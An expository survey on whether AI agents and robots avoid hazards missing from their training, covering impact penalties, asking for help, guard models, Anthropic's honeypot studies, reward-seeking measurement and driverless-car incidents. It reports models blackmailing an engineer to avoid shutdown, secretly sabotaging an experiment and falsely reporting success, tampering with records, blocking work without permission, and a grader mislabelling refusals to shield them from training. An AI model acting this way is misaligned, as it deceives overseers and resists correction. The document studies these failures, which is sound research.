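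Both formulas depend on a forecast, although neither has a term for resin or glass. A robot that has never encountered resin, and has no other knowledge of it, cannot predict that it will get stuck. It will estimate Qᵢ as if resin were whatever it most resembles. With the general penalty, designers don't have to set a separate penalty for each irreversible effect, but the agent still needs some way to learn which effects are irreversible.

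#### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test for such side effects. Its levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of live cells on a grid persist, oscillate or spread. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares and for removing red cells. Fragile green patterns often lie in its way, but damaging them does not change the reward. Wainwright and Eckersley say that penalising damage to green cells would be trivial and beside the point, because real side effects are too numerous to list.

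The side-effect score compares 1,000 states after the end of a run with 1,000 states from a copy of the level in which the agent never acted. Moving a cell by one square counts as about 0.2, moving it by ten squares as 0.96, and creating or destroying it as 1.

In SafeLife, agents trained with PPO learned the tasks but did a lot of damage. Adding a very simple impact penalty produced safe behaviour only in limited scenarios, which is weak evidence about more careful penalties. However, the training levels contain plenty of fragile patterns and lack only a penalty for damaging them, so the test is easier than one in which the hazard itself is new.

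Randomness is a particular problem for reachability penalties. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that random changes make almost every state an agent visits unique. If 40 cells flicker at random, they have about a trillion possible arrangements, so nearly all past states become practically unreachable whatever the agent does. Randomness also affects their own test score. Where cells change randomly, two copies of a level without any agent differ by about 10% of the number of changing cells. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of states sampled, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states instead of 1,000.

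Some levels require the agent to choose which of two patterns to disturb. One grows back and the other doesn't, but disturbing either has much the same immediate effect. An agent that judges impact by the next step cannot tell which will grow back.

#### Compared with what?

An impact penalty needs a baseline, and Wainwright and Eckersley find a fault in each obvious choice. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty includes changes the agent didn't cause. The delivery robot would then have a reason to stop people from opening doors.

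The baseline could instead be the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This requires simulating that world, and the agent can then earn reward by undoing its own good work, for instance by carrying back a parcel it has just delivered.

A third baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, as in the formula for attainable utility preservation. This baseline can favour inaction when safety requires action. A driver who applied it might decide that letting go of the steering wheel was the least disruptive option. Wainwright and Eckersley call the choice of baseline for training an unsolved problem.

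### Stopping or asking for help

An agent that notices an unfamiliar situation can also hand the decision to someone else. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the CoinRun agents that run past misplaced coins. The researchers trained one agent with the coin always on the far right and a second, the expert, with coins in random places. At each step of a test level, the first agent could act for itself or take the expert's action. They ran every method on 1,000 levels.

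With some methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure what to do, such as when its most probable action had a low probability. Others used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector whose network maps familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible and flags new observations that fall too far from the centre. The researchers set each threshold from scores recorded in training. For instance, an agent might ask for help whenever its confidence was lower than in 80% of its training steps.

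The agent collected more coins with every method of asking for help than it did alone. But agents that relied on their own confidence mostly asked for help at the far-right wall, after they had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. Asking at random worked significantly better than using the agent's confidence, and about as well as using the novelty detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because they brought advice early in the level.

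That explanation implies that random asking offers limited protection against hazards. If a coin is within reach for ten timesteps and the agent asks on 20% of them, it has an 89% chance of getting advice at least once. At the top of a staircase, where a single timestep decides the outcome, the chance is 20%.

Trinh and colleagues also trained controllers directly on the test levels to see how well asking for help could work. One controller, which took the screen as input, requested help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another, which took only the agent's internal features as input, requested help less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It seemed to request help near ledges, where coins often lay.

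The researchers conclude that the agent's features leave out the coin because the agent never needed to notice it to earn reward. This is not certain, since the controller might have overlooked information about the coin that the features did contain. But the explanation fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that a similar agent's value estimates hardly changed when the coin was visible. If it is correct, an alarm that uses only the agent's own features can miss a visible hazard.

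#### Results beyond one game

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and tasks for a robot arm. Asking for help at random again worked surprisingly well, and no method came first in more than three environments. Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19, the reverse of the CoinRun result. It seems nobody can yet predict which alarm will suit a new environment.

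Setting the threshold is also hard, because the agent does not encounter the expert or the new tasks before the test. Danesh and colleagues simulate the test by training a weaker copy of the agent on a few tasks and letting the fully trained agent act as the expert. They then choose the threshold that works best for this pair. The thresholds chosen this way worked well in most environments. However, the method requires knowing roughly how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, and the researchers left out environments in which they could not build a good enough simulation.

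A threshold that is too sensitive stops the robot too often. Suppose 1% of ordinary steps trigger an alarm and a delivery takes 200 steps. If the alarms are independent, 87% of harmless deliveries will have at least one. A rate of 0.01% cuts this to 2%, but the robot then stops only for things stranger than 99.99% of what it encountered in training. It might stop at every step in a repainted building.

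Asking too late matters most if the damage is permanent. Plaut and colleagues account for this in their guarantee for irreversible environments by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting point on its own path. If the agent falls into a state worth nothing at the first step while the mentor stays in one worth 1 point per step, the agent is 999 points behind after 1,000 steps, however sensibly it behaves after the fall.

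#### Language-model agents

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether language-model agents stop when they should. They wrote 263 pairs of office-style tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task and refuse or ask in the other, which has a single change such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a broken tool. Seventeen models, all from the spring of 2026 or earlier, acted correctly in an average of 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 59.1% of those that did not. The best agent got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

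Most of these triggers are ordinary faults in a task, so the results do not measure how agents respond to unfamiliar hazards. However, they show a problem that a better novelty detector would not solve. When the trigger emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's output. Several models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

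### A guard tested on hazards it never trained on

The best direct evidence for the optimistic view comes from robots that handle objects. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that takes in the camera image and the robot's proposed action, and blocks the action if it predicts harm. To test the guard on hazards missing from its training, they had GPT-5 invent new ones without showing it their hazard categories or the guard's training data.

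Two hazards remained after screening. In one, an object sits in the gap of a drawer and falls when the robot opens the drawer. In the other, an object stands in the path of a door that the robot is pushing. Three robot control models learned the tasks from safe demonstrations only. Each then ran 40 trials per condition, and neither the robots nor the guard received any further training.

| Control model | Hazard triggered, no guard | Hazard triggered, with guard | Safe task completed, no guard | Safe task completed, with guard |
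|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 90.0% | 22.5% | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| π₀ | 80.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| RT-2 | 82.5% | 30.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| All three | 84.2% | 24.2% | 63.3% | 55.8% |

Robots that had trained only on safe scenes triggered the new hazards in 101 of 120 trials without the guard and in 29 with it. The published totals combine two hazards, a door and a drawer, and the door hazard works much like one that the guard had trained on. But each hazard had only 60 trials, so at least 41 of the 101 unguarded failures must have involved the drawer. Even if all 29 guarded failures did too, the guard reduced the drawer's failure rate from at least 68% to at most 48%, so some protection carried over to the less familiar hazard.

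The guard started from a general vision-language model, which had presumably already learned a good deal about falling objects. Although the guard's safety training left out the hazards, its earlier training probably included them. Two hazards are also too few to estimate a general rate.

The loss in ordinary tasks was nine completions out of 120. That could be chance in a sample of this size, although completions fell with all three control models. If the loss is real, it matters a great deal when hazards are rare. If one task in 1,000 contained such a hazard, then over 1,000 tasks the guard would prevent 0.6 accidents and leave about 75 more tasks unfinished. It would be worth using only if an accident were at least 125 times as bad as an unfinished task.

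### What designers have to cover instead

In Lavaland and the EnvTrap test, agents avoided hazards that had been neither present nor penalised in their training. These results are counterexamples to the strictest form of the coverage claim, but designers still had to supply something in place of the missing hazard. In Lavaland, they supplied a set of readings in which lava looked different from dirt. An impact penalty needs a suitable baseline and an agent that can predict lasting damage. An agent that asks for help needs an alarm that goes off in time and a competent person or program to answer.

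Choosing sensors may well be easier than listing hazards. A sensor that detects shine could reveal resin, oil, ice and wet floors, as well as substances the designers have never heard of. A robot needs a fairly small number of sensors, whereas the list of things that might lie on a floor has no obvious end. But designers choose sensors with familiar dangers in mind, and a robot without a gas sensor will drive into a leak however cautiously it plans.

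Combining the designs has limited benefit because they can miss the same hazards. If inverse reward design and a novelty detector each miss one new hazard in ten, independently, together they miss one in a hundred. But both miss resin that gives the same readings as grey tile. If all their misses are of this kind, the combination still misses one in ten.

None of these designs helps much if every route is unfamiliar and stopping is dangerous. The agent then has to know something about the hazards it faces.

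## Experiments on whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks

A delivery robot that has learned to avoid stairs may later get another job, such as collecting recycling or guiding visitors to a meeting room. The building and its hazards stay the same, but the robot now has to avoid those hazards on trips it never practised. Language-model agents face this problem constantly, since almost every user request is a slightly different task.

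Slutzky, Slor and colleagues argue that better training methods alone may not make safe behaviour carry over to new tasks, because the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a more complicated manner than the quickest way does.

### One stairwell, two offices

Suppose two offices are 10 metres from the robot, one 10 centimetres left of straight ahead and the other 10 centimetres right. If the robot ignores hazards, its headings for the two offices differ by about 1 degree. If a stairwell 4 metres wide lies across the middle of the path, the shortest safe route passes its left end for the left office and its right end for the right office, so the headings differ by about 44 degrees. A network that has learned both routes and blends them for an office straight ahead will drive the robot into the stairwell.

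The Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive the right behaviour is to changes in the task. It is the largest ratio of a change in the right behaviour to the change in the task that produces it. If the constant is 2, changing the task by 0.1 changes the right behaviour by at most 0.2, so an agent can reuse most of what it learned on a neighbouring task. If the constant is 30, the same change in the task can change the right behaviour by as much as 3. Learners usually need more closely spaced examples when the constant is high.

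Slutzky and colleagues prove a result about hazards that an agent has to withstand, such as gusts of wind. Their systems are linear, which means that the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the agent's action and a disturbance. The task sets how heavily the reward penalises each kind of deviation from a target. One controller ignores safety, and the other does as well as possible against the worst disturbances of a limited total size. For a system described by a single number, with the weights on action and effort both set to 1, their theorem reduces to

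Lipschitz constant with safety ≥ (1 / 6a) × Lipschitz constant without safety,

where a is the share of a deviation that would remain after one step if the agent did nothing. At a = 0.01, the safe constant is at least 16.7 times as large. Once a exceeds 1/6, the formula no longer guarantees any difference, and above about 0.26 the theorem doesn't apply. In numerical estimates, however, the safe constant was consistently larger, even for systems outside the theorem's conditions.

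### Copying a careful teacher

Slutzky and colleagues tested the idea on learning agents, which they trained in pairs. One agent in each pair learned to imitate a teacher that took safety into account, and the other learned to imitate a teacher that ignored it. The researchers then measured how far each agent's outputs were from its teacher's, both on tasks from training and on new ones.

In one experiment, a small neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to a target position. One safe teacher avoided banned regions, and another was trained against the worst gusts. In the other experiment, LLaMA-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, handled customer records through a simulated web browser. Its safe teacher, GPT-5.2, had instructions that included telling users before saving personal information and warning them about invalid email addresses. The errors below can be compared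 only within each experiment.

| Agent and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, teacher ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter, teacher avoids banned regions | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter, teacher withstands gusts | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records, teacher ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records, safe teacher | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The customer-records result is the clearer of the two. Moving to new tasks raised the error by 7% for the agent with the unsafe teacher and by 57% for the agent with the safe one. The quadcopter's flying carried over poorly even without safety, with an error 75 times as large on new targets, but it was far worse with either safe teacher.

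The banned regions stayed in the same places when the target moved, so the quadcopter's training included every region it had to avoid. The training also included a teacher that avoided these regions correctly, but the agent still copied that teacher poorly on new journeys. Including every hazard in training is not enough if the agent must also learn how each one affects each task. For example, a building with 50 hazards and 200 possible jobs has 10,000 pairs of hazard and job.

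These experiments don't show how much harm the errors would do, because braking earlier than the teacher counts as an imitation error, just as flying into a banned region does. The agents also learned only by imitation, whereas reinforcement learning would have let them discover the consequences of their own mistakes. A billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and a larger one may start out with much more information about why such precautions matter.

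### Safety training that was nearly all conversation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the fullest study of a coverage gap in a widely used language model. In 2025, its researchers reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Claude 4's training and tested fixes.

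Kutasov and colleagues use the term honeypots for tests that offer a model an unethical way to achieve a goal. In one, the model has the stated goal of serving American interests and reads a company's email. It learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Other honeypots give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

They considered three explanations for the blackmail. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely the cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas the honeypots let it send emails and take other actions.

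Part of their evidence is that further reinforcement learning on harmlessness improved behaviour in the honeypots, which would be surprising if that training had caused the problem. Better safety data also helped. These results reasonably support the diagnosis but do not prove it, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

Other researchers have found a similar divide between conversation and action. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) summarises work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave a misaligned model standard training from human feedback. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Because the model was misaligned before the safety training began, the result shows that conversational training can fail to repair bad behaviour with tools, but it doesn't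 show that a gap in coverage created that behaviour.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give several reasons to expect the divide. A chat prompt usually states the morally important fact in a sentence or two, while an agent may have to piece it together from emails and files. The agent also acts in many small steps, each of which can look harmless. Training with tools would help, but customers can connect a model to software its developer has never seen, so the developer cannot cover every set of tools.

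### Near-copies, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy of training on situations much like the test. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant met a honeypot and resisted the temptation to misbehave. The transcripts totalled 30 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). The average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

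They then produced new transcripts. While the model generated each response, they gave it extra instructions about its values, such as being open about uncertainty and opposing deception, and they removed these instructions before training. The assistant made the same decisions as before, but more often explained why the unethical option was wrong. The best version of these instructions reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger dataset of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

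In the next dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gave advice. The assistant faced no honeypots itself. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as the 85 million tokens of near-copies.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, correct action | 30 million | 15% |
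| Near-copies, action with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, action with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The subject of the advice conversations did little by itself to reduce misbehaviour. For each conversation, Claude drafted a response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly lower than with no added data.

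This is an important counterexample to the coverage claim. The advice conversations gave the model no tools, no threat of being shut down and no chance to blackmail anyone, yet training on them made it much less likely to commit blackmail when all three were present. But the researchers knew which failure they wanted to prevent, and they wrote dilemmas about breaking norms and escaping oversight, which are also at issue in the honeypots. Someone still had to recognise that the underlying principle mattered and include it in the training data.

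Kutasov and colleagues use "reasons" to mean the explanation visible to the user, since they had switched off the model's private reasoning. The responses with explanations may also have been better in other ways, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of explanation from that of general quality.

### Changing what the model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in situations its safety training did not cover, Claude falls back on imitating the AIs described in its pretraining text, many of which are science fiction characters that turn on people. When they gave the AI in the research-sabotage scenario a name other than Claude, it misbehaved much more often. The safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude.

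They tried to change this default directly by training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not concern blackmail or the other honeypots, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large, well-constructed set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (This is the rate for blackmail alone in a differently trained model, so it isn't comparable with the 22% above.)

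In terms of Bayes' rule, the researchers had changed the prior. A list of a model's safety-training environments therefore shows only part of the model's hazard coverage.

A model can also learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test, so the training did more than teach facts. But the models still partly separated themselves from Claude, giving different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think.

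The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least in the harmlessness environments the researchers used. Before this stage, they trained four versions of a smaller Claude model on different sets of documents and conversations. The versions that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning kept their advantage.

#### Tools that nobody needed

Another experiment, by Kutasov and colleagues, came closer to testing the coverage gap. They took conversational training environments, most of which involved a harmful request, and left the user's message unchanged. They added descriptions of tools the model could call and made the system prompts (the background instructions that precede a conversation) longer and more varied. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation.

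Mixing these altered environments with the originals made the honeypot scores improve faster during training. The difference was small but significant. The model apparently benefited from learning that a harmful request is still harmful when it comes with a list of tools. The researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either change could be responsible.

A designer could try the same thing with the delivery robot by putting unused lifts, trolleys and ramps into levels where it already has to avoid stairs. This takes far less work than writing a new safety lesson for each piece of equipment. But it can only help with hazards that look much the same in the new surroundings, so a trolley that rolls downstairs by itself would need its own lesson.

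### Why fixing the test did not fix the model

Training on the near-copies lowered the honeypot scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on a held-out automated assessment, in which another AI system tests the model across a wider range of situations. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the least overall misbehaviour on that assessment, less than the models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of near-copies.

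A likely explanation is that near-copies allow the model to learn a proxy goal. Every example gives the assistant a strong goal and an easy, unethical shortcut. A model can score perfectly either by learning to refuse whenever it recognises this arrangement or by learning to act ethically. In the terms used for the maze experiments, the examples are non-distinguishing, so adding more of them does little to determine which of the two the model learns. In the advice data, the assistant is never the one being tempted, so learning to recognise the arrangement would not help.

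Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model in situations very different from that training. These models differ in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, in which the researchers changed only the data.

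Training on near-copies also makes the test less informative. A blackmail rate of 1% before such training is some evidence of how the model behaves under temptation in general, but the same rate afterwards may show only that the model has learned to handle this kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider the method risky for broad problems but sensible for narrow ones, such as a particular trick for getting around safeguards.

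### New failures in new settings

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for failures the original honeypots did not cover. They invented workplace scenarios and used an AI auditor to play them out with models from six companies. They revised the details of each scenario until at least one model behaved badly, then ran it 20 times per model.

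In one scenario, the agent works at an AI company on an experiment it has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In the run the researchers describe most fully, it replaced a data file with zeros and reported that the job had finished normally. Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the full set of methods from *Teaching Claude Why*, never interfered secretly, but it changed or blocked the experiment without permission in 8 runs and told the team each time.

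In another scenario, a company founder asks the agent to tidy away the record of a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8, Opus 4.5 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but a model that tampers 14% of the time would also have about a 5% chance of not tampering in any of 20 runs.

By contrast, Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original honeypots. The new rates don't estimate how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce it. The search also focused more on some models, including Opus 4.5, than on others, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. They do show that a model with a perfect score on one family of tests can still fail in other scenarios found by a determined search.

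#### A failure that good values might cause

In the most carefully controlled of the new tests, Lynch and colleagues studied models that grade other models. They used 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because following it would help with mass surveillance. The grader only had to record whether the Claude model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

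The researchers kept the transcripts the same and varied one sentence, in which they told the grader how its label would affect future training. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when told that a correct label would discourage such refusals, and in 3.3% when the stated consequence was reversed. Graders from other companies gave wrong labels in 1.1% to 14.4% of calls in the first condition, but all the refusals came from a Claude model and involved causes that Claude models tend to care about.

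Lynch and colleagues do not trace this behaviour to a particular part of training. Teaching a model to care about surveillance could plausibly contribute to it, because the false labels protect refusals to assist with surveillance. If so, broad training in values can fix one safety problem while creating another, since the model would apply a value that served it well as an assistant to a job in which it was supposed to report what happened.

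Clearer instructions helped a great deal. When the rubric stated that even an ethical refusal counted as non-compliance, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls. But someone had to find this hazard before the rubric could address it.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic is not a neutral judge of Claude's safety, because it sells the models, designs many of the tests and decides which experiments to publish. Outsiders also cannot inspect most of the training data. Anthropic has published some unflattering findings, including the weak result from near-copies and the mislabelling by its own models, which reduces the concern about selective reporting but does not remove it. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training that other developers do not share.

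OpenAI has reported similar carry-over using a different method. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small share of conversations about traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a comparison model with the same starting point and the same amount of computation. The benchmarks covered deception, harmful advice and misbehaviour by agents, among other things.

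They also removed subjects from the training. A model trained on these traits only in health conversations improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. Another, trained without health or science conversations, still improved on health tests. This tests carry-over more directly than comparing finished models does, because the researchers chose what to leave out. But OpenAI was also studying its own models.

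Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the results with open models and their own synthetic data. They succeeded with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects in the other models. They suggest that their data may have been too poor to teach those models much, or that newer models had less room to improve. Either explanation would mean that carry-over depends on the model as well as on the variety of its training.

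### Whether variety favours the wrong lesson

The case for varied training assumes that agents will learn the intended general lesson. An agent trained in a thousand environments might learn to be careful everywhere, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards in each one and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, even a very rare habit of reasoning about reward could come to dominate if training was varied enough.

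A short calculation shows how this can happen. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour's weight in a common training method grows, with each batch of attempts, by roughly

k × p × A,

where p is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, A is its average advantage in reward over other attempts, and k is a constant. (The weight is on a logarithmic scale.) Suppose there are 1,000 batches, divided equally among N environments. In each environment, 10% of attempts use a trick that works only there, and 0.1% use a general strategy that works everywhere. Let both have the same advantage.

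Each local trick gains about (1,000/N) × 0.1 × kA = 100kA/N, because only its own environment strengthens it. The general strategy gains 1,000 × 0.001 × kA = kA. With 10 environments, a local trick gains ten times as much as the general strategy. With 100, they gain the same amount, and with 1,000, the general strategy gains ten times as much as a local trick. This calculation ignores changes in p during training and assumes that practice in one environment fully strengthens the strategy in all the others, which may not happen in real training.

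The calculation also applies to other general strategies, such as concern for other people's safety. Variety in training would favour such concern in the same way, provided that it earns reward. If 5% of early attempts show this concern and 0.1% show reward-seeking, reward-seeking needs an advantage 50 times as large to grow as fast at first. Training on documents and advice before reinforcement learning gives good behaviour a head start, which may be one reason it has succeeded.

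The head start matters less where the reward is wrong. If a grader can be fooled in some environments, reward-seeking gets more reward there than honest work, and adding more such environments strengthens it, much as Shen's agents learned to break rules when they were rewarded for it. Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in environments that encourage it. The objection from van der Weij and colleagues is therefore most serious for a designer who adds environments faster than anyone can check their rewards.

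#### Measuring who the model is trying to please

It is hard to tell a reward-seeking model from a well-behaved one, because the two can act identically whenever the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They train one copy of the model on invented documents implying that the grader prefers one style of computer code and the developers prefer another.
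2. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and subtract the second copy's use of the first style from the first copy's.

If the first copy uses that style in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is about zero for a model that follows neither party and negative for one that follows the developers.

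Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, while their preferences between other parties changed much less. When the documents described a conflict between the grader and users or developers, the models often followed the grader's preferences.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded in the late version than in the early one. Such a model might be honest in every graded environment and stop being honest when it concludes that nobody is grading. Adding more graded environments would not reveal this. Leike and colleagues' agents similarly avoided the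 yellow tile only when the supervisor was there.

To check the method, the researchers measured a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit faulty rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so the method does seem to measure the right thing. The trend is less certain to hold in other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

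Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single o3 training run, so their results concern the amount of reinforcement learning, not its variety. The comparison cannot show whether a narrower run of the same length would have produced less reward-seeking, and it does not show what safety training would have changed.

Kutasov and colleagues varied the environments, but they judged the results by behaviour in honeypots. A reward-seeking model would also do well there if it suspected a test. Measuring the grader gap in models trained on their plain and altered environments, with the same computation for each, would show whether the added variety made the models more careful or only more attentive to the grader.

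## What deployed driverless cars show about unforeseen hazards

Driverless cars provide evidence from public roads rather than experiments. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, recalled thousands of its cars at least five times between December 2025 and November 2026. The public account of each recall describes what the cars did but not what their training contained.

### What the makers disclose

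Waymo doesn't publish how much of its driving software comes from reinforcement learning, but its researchers have tested the method. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. A policy that only imitated the human drivers performed well in easy situations, which the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding reinforcement learning with a simple reward cut failures in the most difficult situations by more than 38%. The software in Waymo's cars may differ greatly from this research policy.

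A driverless car also relies on maps, fixed rules, remote staff and limits on where it may drive, and a fault in any of these can cause an incident. A failure on the road is therefore only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. It is still relevant to hazard coverage, because engineers who write rules or collect driving data must also decide which hazards to include.

An incident report can show what the car did and sometimes whether it detected the hazard. If the car recognized flood water, its designers had presumably foreseen floods, but the software that chooses its speed may never have trained on floods. The reports also leave out hazards that the cars handled well, so they don't give a failure rate.

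### The Tempe crash of 2018

More is known about a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, because federal investigators examined the software's design as well as the car's data. An Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was then travelling at about 43 mph and was more than 100 metres away from her. Hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres.

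The designers had not planned for pedestrians who cross the road away from a marked crossing. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and switched between labels such as vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. A built-in delay, meant to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, then kept it from braking for one second.

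The designers had accounted for pedestrians, but not for pedestrians outside crossings. Adding that case might not have been enough, since the changing labels and the braking delay would have remained. The Board gave the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

### A simulated flood and a real one

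In February 2026, Waymo presented a world model, a program that generates realistic driving scenes for simulation. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and traffic, or convert an ordinary dashcam recording. The program produces what the car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers) would pick up. Waymo's examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

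Such a tool could add kinds of hazard that no Waymo car has encountered, but somebody still has to think of each hazard or at least request scenes varied enough to include it. The simulation must also reproduce the hazard's effect on the car. Waymo's announcement describes how the generated water looks to the sensors but not how it would affect the wheels or engine. If a simulated car could drive through deep water without damage or penalty, more floods in training would teach it to do so. The announcement mentions both preparing and testing the cars, but doesn't make clear whether the flood scene was used for training.

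On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. The car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

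This was a wrong response to a hazard that the car had at least partly recognised. The filing does not explain why the car responded wrongly. Suppose that stopping on a fast road costs 2 points, because another car might run into the back of it, and that entering impassable water costs 100. If the water has a 30% chance of being impassable, entering it costs 30 points on average, so the car should stop. It could still drive in for either of these reasons:

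- It underestimates the danger. If it puts the chance of impassable water at 1%, entering appears to cost only 1 point.
- It puts too low a price on the harm. If the penalty is 5 points instead of 100, entering appears to cost 1.5 points even with the correct probability.

The first error could come from training on too few floods, or on floods that looked different, such as still water in a cul-de-sac. The second would come from a fault in the reward or in whatever rule serves the same purpose. Either error would produce the same visible behaviour. Waymo described the defect as limited to "higher speed roadways", where stopping is more dangerous, so the software may have given too much weight to the risk of stopping, but this is a guess.

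### Narrowing the operating domain

Waymo had no permanent remedy for the flood defect when it filed the recall. As an interim remedy, it had narrowed the cars' operating domain on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Waymo called these restrictions "additional", which suggests that it already had some. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

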